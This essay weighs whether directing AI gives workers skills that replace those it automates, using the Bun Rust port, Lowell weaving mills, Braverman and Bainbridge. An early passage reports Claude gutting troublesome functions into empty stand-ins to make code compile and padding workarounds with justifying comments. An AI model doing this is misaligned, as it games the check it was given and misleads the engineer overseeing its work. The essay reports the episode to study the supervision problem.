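# Does Working Through AI Give People New Skills in Place of the Ones It Automates?

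## What it would mean for a new skill to replace an old one

In AI-mediated work, a person gets a task done mainly by instructing an AI system and judging its output. Programmers, writers, analysts and doctors now do some of this work, and the more they do, the less time they spend on the tasks they trained for. Researchers, employers and educators disagree about whether these people gain a new skill, and whether that skill can do what the old one did. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "deskilling" and "replace" to mean different things.

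The programmer Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), gives an unusually detailed account of one such job. Bun is a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, before language models could help, in a programming language called Zig. By 2026 it had grown to 535,496 lines, and it kept producing memory bugs, many of them of a kind that the compiler for another language, Rust, catches before the program ever runs. In May 2026 Sumner moved the whole codebase to Rust in 11 days, as the one engineer supervising many copies of Anthropic's Claude. The work divided roughly like this:

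| | Sumner | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chose a mechanical translation, all at once; spent about three hours discussing how Zig patterns should map to Rust; read over the guides | Wrote the guides; proposed how long each piece of memory should live |
| Writing | Tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448 | Wrote the Rust, at a peak of about 1,300 lines a minute, with up to 64 copies running at once |
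| Checking | Read outputs as they came in; read much of the Rust side by side with the Zig; confirmed that the tests were really running | Had two further copies review each change and look for reasons it would fail |
| Correcting | Changed the instructions when the process went wrong | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then the failing tests |
| Deciding | Tried the program out, then merged the new code | |

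The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, which the team has since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is partly a vendor's account of its own product. But the port is in real use. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

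At one point Claude took an instruction to get the code compiling as permission to replace the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. It also began writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the work to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem went away within a few hours.

That example involved two kinds of skill. Field skill is the ability to do the work of an occupation oneself, such as writing code, reading a scan or keeping accounts. Supervisory skill is the ability to get good work from AI by choosing what to delegate, giving instructions, and checking and correcting the results. Fixing the reviewers' instructions instead of the code took supervisory skill. Noticing that the long comments were suspicious looks more like field skill, which a programmer gains from reading a lot of bad code.

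The Bun port is hard to use as evidence about whether new skills can replace old ones, because Sumner had both kinds. His decision to translate everything at once came from having ported another large tool by hand years earlier. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, remembers Sumner gaining that experience as a newcomer who jumped into problems he was not yet equipped to solve, got mediocre results and learned a great deal. We can't tell from this case how the 11 days would have gone for someone who had skipped that experience.

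### Lost skills and jobs that need less skill

"Deskilling" can mean either that a person loses a skill they once had or that a job comes to require less skill than it did. Writers often switch between the two meanings without saying so.

The sense that applies to jobs has a long history in the study of work. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, traces it to Harry Braverman's 1970s book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, and reads Braverman as mostly concerned with who gets to decide that a skill should go. Braverman's followers argued that capitalism steadily strips the skill out of work. Attewell (1987), in *The Deskilling Controversy*, attacked this thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds, and the dispute was never settled. Kunst (2019), in *Deskilling Among Manufacturing Production Workers*, later found evidence for the thesis in at least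 one part of the economy, with substantial deskilling on the factory floor since the 1950s as automation cut the demand for skilled craftsmen. The usual comparison of white-collar with production workers had hidden this deskilling.

A machinist can keep all their skill and find that no one will pay for it. A doctor can slowly lose diagnostic skill through lack of practice, even though the job still requires it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, does not separate these problems. It warns that people who stop using a skill may get worse at it, and then that people with little training can do the same work with AI, which pushes wages down. Both may well be true, but a training programme that kept people's skills from eroding would not stop wages from falling.

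Medical educators have done the most to define a further distinction within the personal sense. Quinn (2026), in *AI In Dental Education*, adopts a *Nature Medicine* article's distinction between deskilling, where an experienced clinician's established competence erodes, and never-skilling, where a learner fails to build the competence at all because AI did too much of the reasoning during training. A third term, mis-skilling, covers people who pick up the AI's errors, as Berzin (2025) explains in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*. Quinn notes that a never-skilled dentist is not necessarily bad at using AI. Never-skilling is hard to spot because the person may look fluent in any task where the AI is present.

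*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that the first doctors to work with AI are less likely to end up without the old skills than later generations are. If so, good results from today's experienced supervisors are weak evidence of how their successors will do.

### Performance and learning

The Bun port produced a lot of output, but output alone is poor evidence of what anyone learned. Psychologists have for decades distinguished performance, which an observer can measure during practice or just afterwards, from learning, the relatively permanent change that lets a person do the task after a long gap or in a new setting. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, review experiments in which the two diverge, sometimes moving in opposite directions.

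In a 1968 experiment, people practised following a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon after. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

It is hard not to think of an AI assistant here. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, makes the connection with some simple notation. Let Y be the immediate output: the essay, the code, the solved problem. Let K₀ be what a person can do without the tool before a period of using it, and K₁ what they can do without it afterwards. What they have learned is then

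ΔK = K₁ − K₀

and a fair measurement of it includes a delay and some unfamiliar problems. Y can rise while ΔK stays at zero or goes negative. The usage logs of AI companies record Y in enormous quantities and do not record ΔK, so they can't tell us which is happening. For the Bun port, Y was a change of about a million lines. Sumner's ΔK is anyone's guess.

Fan's K is unassisted performance, which is the right test for field skill but doesn't quite work for supervisory skill, since nobody can supervise an AI that is switched off. A fair test of supervisory skill would keep the AI on and change something else. The tester could wait six months, swap in a different model, or plant errors in the output and count how many the person finds.

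Why would help during practice hurt later? The usual explanation goes under the name "desirable difficulties": conditions that make practice harder, and that often produce more mistakes at the time, tend to make learning last longer. Soderstrom and Bjork's review has many examples:

- Students read short passages and then either reread them or tried to recall them, with no feedback. After five minutes the rereaders remembered more. After two days, and again after a week, the students who had tried to recall were ahead, even though their practice had brought back only about 70% of the text.
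- People who see the word "whale" and have to guess its partner almost always guess wrong (the answer was "mammal"). They still remember the pair better than people who simply read it.
- Trainees who diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant made more errors when the practice problems varied a lot. Later they solved more new ones.

In each case, people seem to learn partly through the effort of retrieving an answer, or of making a mistake and correcting it. If an assistant takes over that effort, they may miss that part of the learning.

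People are also bad at judging how much they have learned. In one study, over 93% of undergraduates picked cramming over spaced study as the more effective method, though a century of evidence shows that spacing works better. So a worker's sense of having learned a lot from an AI session shouldn't count for much as evidence that they did or didn't.

A difficulty is desirable only if it lies in the operations that make up the skill, such as weighing one diagnosis against another. Greengrass (2026) points out in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* that duplicated information and clumsy interfaces also create difficulty, and that a doctor loses nothing when software removes them.

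It is less clear how far these results apply to a career. Most of the experiments last days or weeks and use word lists, hand movements or textbook exercises. Applying them to ten years of programming is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation. The results are also compatible with people learning from supervising AI, because finding a subtle error in someone else's code can take a lot of effort. If the principle holds, people should get better at whichever operations they still perform with effort, and the remaining question is which operations those are.

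### Three senses of "replace"

Suppose that supervisory skill is real and that a worker has plenty of it. There are at least three things someone might mean by saying that it has replaced the worker's field skill:

- In the economic sense, the new skill earns as much as the old one did.
- In the functional sense, it secures good results even when the AI is wrong. The last clause is what makes this a test at all, since anyone's supervision looks fine while the AI is right.
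- In the personal sense, it grows with practice and stays with the person, as a craft does, and doesn't have to be learned afresh with every new tool.

Airline pilots show how a new skill can pass the economic and personal tests but fail the functional one. Belshaw uses them to illustrate an argument from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the rare, hard cases and removes the practice they need to handle them. Suppose a captain has spent twenty years mostly managing an autopilot. The airline pays a full salary for this skill, so it passes the economic test. The captain has become better at it over time and will still be good at it next year, so it also passes the personal test. Then the autopilot disconnects in bad weather, and the captain has to fly by hand but is out of practice. The new skill fails the functional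 test just when the passengers' safety depends on the captain.

Long division, another of Belshaw's examples, is nearly the opposite case. Hardly anyone earns a living by operating a calculator, but people who have forgotten long division can still get correct answers with one, because calculators are almost never wrong. Whether a new skill passes the functional test therefore depends partly on how reliable the tool is. A supervisory skill that would be inadequate with an unreliable AI might be enough with a very reliable one.

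Antoun argues in *When GenAI changes the task, what happens to the worker?*, a brief on the European Union's digital skills platform, that as AI takes over first drafts, a worker's value moves towards framing the question and judging the result. That may be right, but a skill can also become a larger part of a job without the job requiring more of it, which *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills* (2025) calls reweighting. A skill's relative weight is the amount of it that a role demands, divided by the total for all the skills in the role. Suppose a programming job needs 6 units of coding and 2 of checking, so that checking is a quarter of the total. If AI cuts the coding requirement to 2, checking becomes half of the total, but the job needs no better checking than before, and the total skill it needs has fallen from 8 units to 4. Both "judgement matters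 more than ever" and "the job has been deskilled" would be true of that job. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2021) notes that the role left after deskilling tends no longer to command the same salary.

### The views and the questions that divide them

Some people think the new skills do replace the old, because the valuable part of the work has moved from producing things to directing and judging. Others think that supervising AI requires field skill but doesn't maintain it, so today's supervisors are relying on existing skill that nobody is renewing. An intermediate view is that the outcome depends on how much of the thinking the worker still does. One researcher quoted by JMIR, a publisher of digital-health journals, reports deskilling where AI substitutes for mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" where using it requires effort.

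These views make different predictions, and five factual questions separate them:

1. Do people get better at using AI with practice? If they don't, there is no new skill to do the replacing.
2. Do newcomers learn a field by working through AI? Sumner learned to program the slow way, and people starting now may not.
3. Do experienced workers keep the skills needed to check AI? The captain in bad weather is the worry here.
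4. Will skill in using AI keep its value as AI improves? A rule against paragraph-long excuses is worth something only while models write them.
5. Will employers pay for the new skills and the practice behind them? Practice takes working hours, often on tasks that the AI would have finished sooner.

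## The view that working with AI builds skills that take the place of the old

The best arguments for this view come from history. Machines have taken over skilled work many times, and the people who ran them often developed skills that nobody had before. Cotton weaving in Lowell, Massachusetts, is unusually well documented, because one mill's payroll records show how long workers took to learn the new skill and how much more cloth they made once they had learned it.

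### The weavers of Lowell

A handloom weaver raised and lowered the threads, sent the shuttle across and beat each new thread into place, thousands of times a day. The first power looms did all of that and left the weaver to deal with whatever ran out or went wrong. The yarn in the shuttle lasted only a few minutes, threads broke, and now and then a shuttle stuck in the cloth and the loom snapped hundreds of threads at once. Until mills adopted a device called the weft fork, mostly in the 1870s, a loom that had run out of yarn kept going, and the weaver had to notice, stop it and wind it back.

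Bessen (2008), in *More Machines or Better Machines?*, worked out what this left for a weaver to be good at. Bessen is an economist at Boston University's law school. A loom makes cloth only while it runs, and in his model the share of the time that it runs is

u = 1 / (1 + Σ (Tᵢ + I) / Mᵢ)

The sum covers each kind of interruption i. Mᵢ is the average number of minutes the loom runs before that interruption, Tᵢ is how long the weaver takes to deal with it, and I is how long the loom first stands idle because the weaver is busy with another loom. If there is only one kind of interruption, and it comes after every six minutes of running, the loom runs 86% of the time when each stop takes one minute in all and 75% when each takes two. A new weaver might keep it running only 20% of the time, because beginners worked slowly, caused some of the faults themselves and noticed others only after real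 damage had been done.

The more looms a weaver tends, the more they have to anticipate problems, catch them early and decide which loom to go to next. People who run several AI coding agents at once face a similar problem.

Bessen's figures for comparable coarse cloth show what happened over the century (the last column is the product of the two before it):

| Year | Mill | Looms per weaver | Yards per loom-hour | Yards per weaver-hour |
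|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | Handloom (estimate) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1835 | Lawrence Company, Lowell | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7 |
| 1855 | Lawrence Company, Lowell | 3.4 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1876 | Boott Mills, Lowell | 5.7 | 4.1 | 23 |
| 1901 | Average of three mills | 7.3 | 5.1 | 37 |

The most important rows are the two for the Lawrence Company, which kept the same looms throughout. Each loom made no more cloth per hour in 1855 than in 1835, but each weaver made about 80% more.

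Learning to do this was slow. New weavers improved over six months or longer, and those who started on three or four looms took longer than those who started on two. The mill lost about 2,800 yards of cloth when training one person on two looms, and about 10,500 when training one on three. In 1842, during a depression, the Lowell mills gave their existing weavers a third loom. Even experienced weavers couldn't keep up, so the mills had to slow the looms by about 15%, and took about a year and a half to return to the old speed.

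Output per weaver at the Lawrence Company grew by 2.9% a year between 1835 and 1855. Bessen attributes about 0.1 percentage points of this to the mill substituting machinery for labour as wages rose, at most 0.3 to inventions, and most of the rest to what weavers learned on the job. He credits this learning with a third to a half of technical progress over the whole century, which included many more inventions.

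This is partly an argument by elimination, and the detailed records come from a single room of 144 looms. Some historians have thought that the mills simply made people work harder. Bessen replies that effort should then have peaked in June and July 1842, when the weavers had their third loom and the mill had not yet cut the rate it paid per yard, but output showed no clear trend until it rose in early 1844. As a rough independent check, he compares the output lost in the changeover, about 15% of a year's output per loom, with the loss of about 18% expected from the learning curves of new recruits. Learning seems the better explanation, though harder work may well have played some part.

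Bessen (2011), in *Was Mechanization De-Skilling?*, argues that mechanisation removed some of the weavers' tasks but made skill at the remaining ones more valuable. Okazaki describes something similar in Japanese silk weaving in the early twentieth century, where power looms took over the routine tasks and left weavers to concentrate on the rest, such as supplying new thread and stopping the loom. The conventional view among economic historians, as Katz and Margo summarise it, is that nineteenth-century manufacturing deskilled work by replacing craftsmen with machines and unskilled labour.

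The Lowell mills are strong evidence that a new skill can take over the function of an old one. Most of the job was handling a machine that kept going wrong, and the weavers did this without relying on hand weaving. Bessen stresses that the skill they learned was not a traditional one.

The history of weaving shows that a trade can gain a new skill, but it is weaker evidence that the people who lose the old skill gain the new one. Bessen's *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003) reports that the Lowell weavers of the 1830s were mostly young women from farms. The MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology* (2026) reports that Britain's handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers in 1806 but 25% less by 1820. For many people who had the old skill, the new one came too late or went to other workers.

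### Expertise that moves

Autor (2024), a labour economist at MIT, makes a more general version of the argument in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He defines expertise as the competence a particular task requires, and says it earns higher pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but the controllers' median pay in 2022 was nearly four times as high because their work takes years to learn.

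On this account, the expertise people need changes with technology. Before the Industrial Revolution, the valued workers were artisans who could make a whole musket or wagon wheel. Factories destroyed the value of much of that expertise, and later created demand for machinists, electricians, typists and bookkeepers, who needed training to work with particular tools and rules. Computers then turned out to follow rules better than people did. They also made information easy to get, which raised the value of people who could decide how to use it, mostly professionals with degrees.

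Autor thinks AI could partly reverse this last change. Because AI can support judgement as well as supply information, people with some relevant training could make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers or software engineers. He says this is attainable, but that he is not forecasting it. Tawil (2026) therefore counts him among the "conditional optimists" in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment survey.

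Autor's argument gives the replacement view only limited support, because his workers still need a foundation in the field. He compares AI to a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer a lot of time but can easily injure a hobbyist. Workers might need less field skill than before, but they would still need some and a way to acquire it. Autor also pictured AI mainly as an adviser to a person who makes the decision, whereas a job like the Bun port leaves the person much less to practise.

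Supporters often point to studies in which the least experienced workers gain most from AI. In one, new or less skilled customer service agents became 34% more productive. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that this should not reassure us about how people develop, since much of the work in such jobs is retrieving information, which the AI does for them. In Fan's notation, the 34% is a rise in Y and does not measure ΔK. Autor seems to regard the matter as open. One of the questions for the field in his March 2026 lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, is how AI could be designed to help people acquire expertise.

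### Compilers and abstraction

Programmers have their own version of the historical argument, and many find it the most persuasive because they have lived through part of it.

In the early 1950s, a programmer wrote instructions for one specific machine and kept track of where each number was stored in its memory. A compiler automates much of this work by translating a more readable language into machine instructions. With IBM's compiler for the language Fortran, released in 1957, a scientist could write a calculation in something close to an ordinary formula. Many programmers had doubted that a compiler could produce code as efficient as their own. Later languages automated more of the work, including deciding when a program can safely reuse a piece of memory.

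Most programmers today can't write machine instructions by hand, and hardly anyone thinks of them as deskilled. They put their effort into other things, such as designing programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, organising data so that a search takes milliseconds, and dividing work so that fifty people can do it at once. Few of these skills would have been much use to someone who spent all day tracking memory addresses. Moving Bun from Zig to Rust was a small step of this kind, since it let the compiler catch more of the memory bugs.

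The argument is that AI adds another layer of abstraction to programming. A programmer describes in English what a program should do, an AI turns the description into code, and programmers build new skills on top of that layer, as they did with earlier ones. This also explains why older programmers might underrate the new skills. In 1957, a programmer proud of writing machine code by hand would have seen clearly what Fortran was taking away, but could not have foreseen what people would do with the time it saved.

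The argument depends heavily on whether turning English into code resembles turning Fortran into machine instructions. It also requires only a few people to keep the low-level skill, since someone has to write the compilers.

### Abilities that nobody needs

So far the case has been that people gain something. A separate line of argument is that what they lose often doesn't matter.

The blogger carlolc defends this view in *No, AI won't deskill students*, a response to the University of Chicago's June 2026 announcement that it would give every student access to Claude. Carlolc sets aside the pleasure and independence that skills bring and considers only skills we still need. People lost the ability to do long division after they stopped needing it, so carlolc thinks "deskilling" is the wrong word for that loss.

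The post then argues that, for any task someone might hand to an AI, people will either build the skill or not need it. If the AI is bad at the task, those who don't build the skill will hand in bad work and get bad marks. If the AI is reliably good at it, people lose nothing by letting the skill go. carlolc admits that a student may need a skill and find out too late, but blames this on assessment that lets fluent, empty work pass.

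One objection is that people can't judge work they couldn't have produced. carlolc replies that producing and judging are different skills, and that people often have one without the other. A good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel without being able to write one, and many football coaches were mediocre players. Producing work is one way to learn to judge it, but people could also learn by judging the AI's work and having someone correct their mistakes.

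This is correct but incomplete, because much professional work falls between the dilemma's two cases. A tool can be reliable and still need checking. Suppose an AI gets 199 legal memos out of 200 right. A lawyer who never checks them will do well on almost any day, so wanting to do good work gives them little reason to learn to spot the bad one. But if the bad memo loses a client their house, someone needed that skill.

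The editor and the coach are also less helpful examples than they seem, because neither learned to judge by supervising alone. Most editors have spent years reading closely, and even a coach who was a mediocre player has played. The examples show that a good judge needn't be an excellent producer, but not how much experience of producing a judge needs.

carlolc allows two exceptions. Some habits form most easily early on, before a student starts leaning on a machine. And some emergencies leave no time to learn, so a few surgeons and pilots have to keep skills they rarely use. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) draws the line differently, and holds that people should avoid losing certain "fundamental" skills to AI. It sees nothing wrong with a pocket calculator, but something wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date, or to write one's first academic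 essay. On that view, a skill can be worth keeping even if a machine does the task well.

### Skill that lies in a network

In *The Age of De-Skilling*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, the New York University philosopher Appiah (2025) questions the assumption that a skill has to be in one person's head. He borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, who could talk perfectly well about elms without being able to tell an elm from a beech, because other people could tell them apart. Similarly, nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, and Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using results he trusted but had not re-derived. Much of what we call a person's competence is knowing whom and what to rely on.

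It follows that we should compare people who use AI with people who don't, instead of comparing people against AI. His medical example is colonoscopy. Doctors who had grown used to AI help became somewhat worse at finding polyps without it, but studies covering 24,000 patients found that AI help raised detection by roughly 20% overall. If the doctor and the software together miss fewer cancers, he thinks it would be irresponsible for the doctor to work alone out of pride.

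Appiah also thinks new skills are appearing. After spreadsheets arrived, accountants spent less time adding up columns and more on tax strategy and risk. At a pulp mill that switched to computer control in the 1980s, an operator told the psychologist Shoshana Zuboff that "just thinking has become part of my job". Appiah cites a 2024 study in which programmers using an AI assistant spent less time writing code and more time assessing it, and concludes that the skill had moved from composing to supervising. That conclusion is premature, because the study shows how the programmers spent their time, and people can spend more time checking code without getting better at it.

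Some losses worry him, including the loss of reserves, meaning abilities that people seldom need but must have when things go wrong. It is enough for someone in the system to have them. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigating by the stars in case an enemy jammed GPS, and a few officers who are good at it may be enough for a whole fleet. He suggests that lawyers and analysts who mostly approve what software has drafted do regular drills in which they have to challenge the software.

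Appiah is more troubled by what he calls constitutive de-skilling, the erosion of capacities such as judgement, imagination and empathy. Someone who has lost these can't rely on a colleague for them the way Putnam relied on botanists' knowledge of elms. Appiah expects the damage to be gradual, as people choose from the plausible replies the system offers and lose the habit of looking for their own. This is more a worry than a finding, but it limits how far the network argument can go. He says himself that "collaboration presupposes competence", and most defenders of AI-mediated work say the human will contribute judgement.

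### Where the analogies strain

A person who directs AI may be practising something harder than weavers did, but is likely to get far fewer repetitions, and fewer still as the models improve. On Bessen's estimates of how often yarn ran out or broke, a weaver with three looms in the 1840s would have had something to fix about every two minutes, or several hundred times in a working day of twelve and a half hours. In the Bun port, Claude fixed the compiler errors, and Sumner mostly had the much rarer failures of the process itself to learn from.

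The weavers could also see their mistakes almost at once. Even someone who had never woven by hand could see a broken thread, and because experienced weavers were paid by the yard, they lost money every minute a loom stood idle. Some work done with AI also gives quick feedback. Faulty code, for example, fails its tests within minutes. But a flawed business plan may take a year to fail, and even then it may be impossible to tell why.

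*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites de Véricourt and Gürkan's explanation of why people who supervise AI may not find out whether it beats their own judgement, a problem they call verification bias. If, for example, a doctor accepts an AI's advice to skip a biopsy, nobody examines the tissue, and the doctor doesn't learn whether the advice was right. After many such cases, the doctor could be more confident but no more skilled.

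It also isn't clear that someone without field skill can see an AI's errors the way a farm girl could see a broken thread. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and software sorted pictures of similar birds and looked for fake hotel reviews. People were better than the software at sorting the birds, and the two together did better than either alone. With the reviews, where people were worse than the software, they overruled it too often and made the results worse. This is only one experiment, but it fits the suspicion that supervising a task well depends partly on being good at it.

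The comparison with compilers has a different weakness. Programmers could stop reading machine instructions because compilers almost never get them wrong, and when one does, specialists fix the bug for everyone. A compiler also works from a complete and exact description of what the program should do, whereas an English instruction leaves a great deal for the AI to fill in. During the Bun port, Claude replaced a function with an empty stand-in, which no Fortran compiler ever did.

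Defenders of the view can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that the third loom at Lowell looked like a failure for more than a year. Someone who had studied the mills in the autumn of 1842 would have concluded that weavers could handle only two. Silberzahn (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, applies the case to AI and concludes that companies should expect a serious training problem, as with other new technologies. If practice and feedback don't come with the job, employers can supply them. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, told Communications of the ACM that training should shift towards critical thinking skills specific to AI use. Appiah's drills would help, and so would carlolc's proposal to make people judge the machine's work and correct them when they judge it badly.

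There is some support for this in Lowell too. Most of the weavers who received a third loom in June 1842 were already experienced, but years of minding two looms had not taught them to mind three. They learned because the owners changed the job and put up with the lost cloth. The owners could also count on using the same looms for decades, while an AI model may be out of date within a year. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in the *Journal of Expertise*, describe an emerging expert, the "AI orchestrator", who validates work they might not be able to do themselves. But they warn that such expertise "is not guaranteed", because AI appears to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to form the necessary judgement.

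Another reply is that AI will become reliable enough for the compiler comparison to hold, and on many tasks it may. But then people would have little need for skill at catching its errors, just as they now have little need for long division, and the skill that replaced the old ones would be deciding what to ask for. That is roughly what happened with compilers, and programmers benefited. Before AI becomes that reliable, though, there is a period when people stop checking a model's work because it is usually right, even though it still makes enough errors to need checking.

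## The view that supervising AI depends on old skills and does not maintain them

Critics of the replacement view worry that people will lose the ability to check AI while it still needs checking, because they developed that ability through work they once did by hand and no longer practise. The argument is older than AI: part of it comes from a Marxist book about who controls factory work, and most of the rest from a five-page paper about people who monitor machines.

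### Planning and doing

Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that managers use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution. He started with the ideas of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management". Taylor wanted a planning department to work out every job at least a day ahead and give each worker written instructions, including the time allowed. He said openly that the system would reach its full potential only when less capable, and therefore cheaper, men ran almost all the machines.

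Numerical control, which began to spread through metalworking in the 1960s, let managers go further. Before it, a machinist took a drawing, worked out the cuts, set up the machine and made the part. With numerical control, a punched tape guided the machine, and firms split the job between a programmer who planned the cuts at a desk, a low-paid typist who punched the tape, and an operator who minded the machine. Braverman argued that the technology did not require this split, since machinists already knew the metal-cutting a programmer needed. Firms did it because it was cheaper. In one survey, companies estimated that training an operator cost about twelve times as much for conventional machines as for the new ones.

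Many of the first programmers were skilled machinists. Later, firms increasingly hired graduates of two-year colleges, who, according to Braverman, learned only "the shadow of the process" and not the craft of cutting metal.

Taylor's system left workers to carry out tasks that others had planned, whereas people who direct AI keep some of the planning and hand over the tasks. Braverman's college graduates may have been able to plan work they couldn't do because a numerically controlled machine follows its tape exactly and anyone with a gauge can measure the finished part. People who supervise AI often can't count on it to follow instructions exactly or check its work so easily.

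The main objection to Braverman is that new skilled work kept appearing. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, sets the deskilling thesis against a century of American jobs (sales and service work make up the rest):

| Share of US workers | 1900 | 1970 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 4% | 14% | 16% |
| Managers and proprietors | 6% | 8% | 11% |
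| Clerical | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Craftsmen and foremen | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Machine operatives and labourers | 26% | 23% | 12% |
| Farmers and farm labourers | 38% | 3% | 4% |

The share of American 17-year-olds who had finished high school also rose, from about 6% in 1900 to over 80% by the end of the century. The extra schooling kept raising people's pay, which is hard to explain unless employers wanted at least some of the skills it taught.

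Braverman had anticipated much of this and replied that the census ignores what farm workers know, that it counts factory operatives as semi-skilled just because they work with machines, and that many workers never use their education. Adler finds some truth in these replies but doesn't think they can show that the overall trend was deskilling, and I don't see how they could either. Studies that measured skill in other ways mostly found modest upgrading.

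But an average can rise while particular people lose out. Kunst, using data from more than 160 countries, finds fewer and fewer factory jobs in which people with little schooling can learn a skill that pays. Kunst also cites Autor's finding that, among Americans without a college degree, nearly all occupational change from 1970 to 2016 was from mid-level jobs towards the lowest-level ones. Skilled work kept appearing, but much of it went to other people, as it had when power looms replaced handloom weavers.

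### Bainbridge's operator

Braverman was writing mainly about workers who lost the planning. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what happens to the people who stay in charge of the machine. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial plants that run a continuous process, with some examples from aircraft. The argument goes like this:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the system and takes over when it goes wrong.
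2. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with very few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Since something has usually gone wrong by then, the operator needs to be better than average.
3. It also requires diagnostic skill. The operator has to work out what is happening from a knowledge of the process, and may have to invent a response.
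4. Both skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. Such a person may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.
5. The next generation never had the skills to lose. People develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. The first automated plants had former manual operators watching them, and Bainbridge reported concern that these plants were "riding on their skills".

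If the operator only watches and calls someone more experienced when necessary, that colleague may be out of practice too. Watching is also difficult, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy out numbers without taking them in.

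Bainbridge also argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, it is unclear on what basis the person should overrule it. She called this "an impossible task".

Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, training should teach general strategies. Automatic systems should fail obviously. Where a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. The most reliable plants might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

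The point about manual control matters less for AI, because a programmer reviewing code can usually take an afternoon and ask a colleague, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't short of time. The points about diagnosis and the next generation apply almost unchanged. Language models' failures are also often not obvious, because their wrong answers tend to be as fluent as their right ones.

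One hopeful point in the paper is that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their ordinary work. An AI that makes many visible mistakes may keep its supervisor's skills in use for the same reason. The supervisor would get less practice as the mistakes became rarer and harder to see.

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little human input. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need solid knowledge of a field before they can step in, and that newcomers who rely on agents may never acquire it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that a system for dividing tasks between people and AI should sometimes give people work that the AI would have done more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. This is much like Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift.

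### Engineers who supervise Claude

Some people who supervise AI in their jobs make the same argument. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about working with Claude and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results that December as *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. The staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so they were still doing a lot of checking.

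The study calls its central worry the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervision, and supervision requires the coding skills that may fade as people use Claude. One engineer worried less about being unable to code alone than about being unable to use AI safely on important work.

Some staff described how they thought the loss happened. One said that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to it, but they learn how the whole system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so they learn less about the system. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall them instantly in conversation, but now has to ask the AI.

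This complicates the idea, which Greengrass applied to medical software, that people lose nothing when a tool removes difficulty that isn't part of the skill. Even if reading the wrong file seems wasted when an engineer is fixing one bug, it may later help the engineer judge whether somebody else's fix will break another part of the program.

A senior engineer in the study mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by doing software engineering "the hard way". They thought a junior person would have to make a deliberate effort to keep improving. A security engineer needed experience to spot the danger in a proposal from Claude, which they described as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior might suggest.

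Delegating only what they could check would help, and many people said they tried to. But one engineer started by delegating the work they were least able to check. They first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, while still writing their own code in Python, which they knew. They compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only on unfamiliar routes and now used on their daily commute.

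People also had fewer occasions to step in. In Anthropic's records of its staff using Claude's coding tool, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August 2025. The number of times a person wrote to it per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Part of this change may be because people were giving it different tasks.

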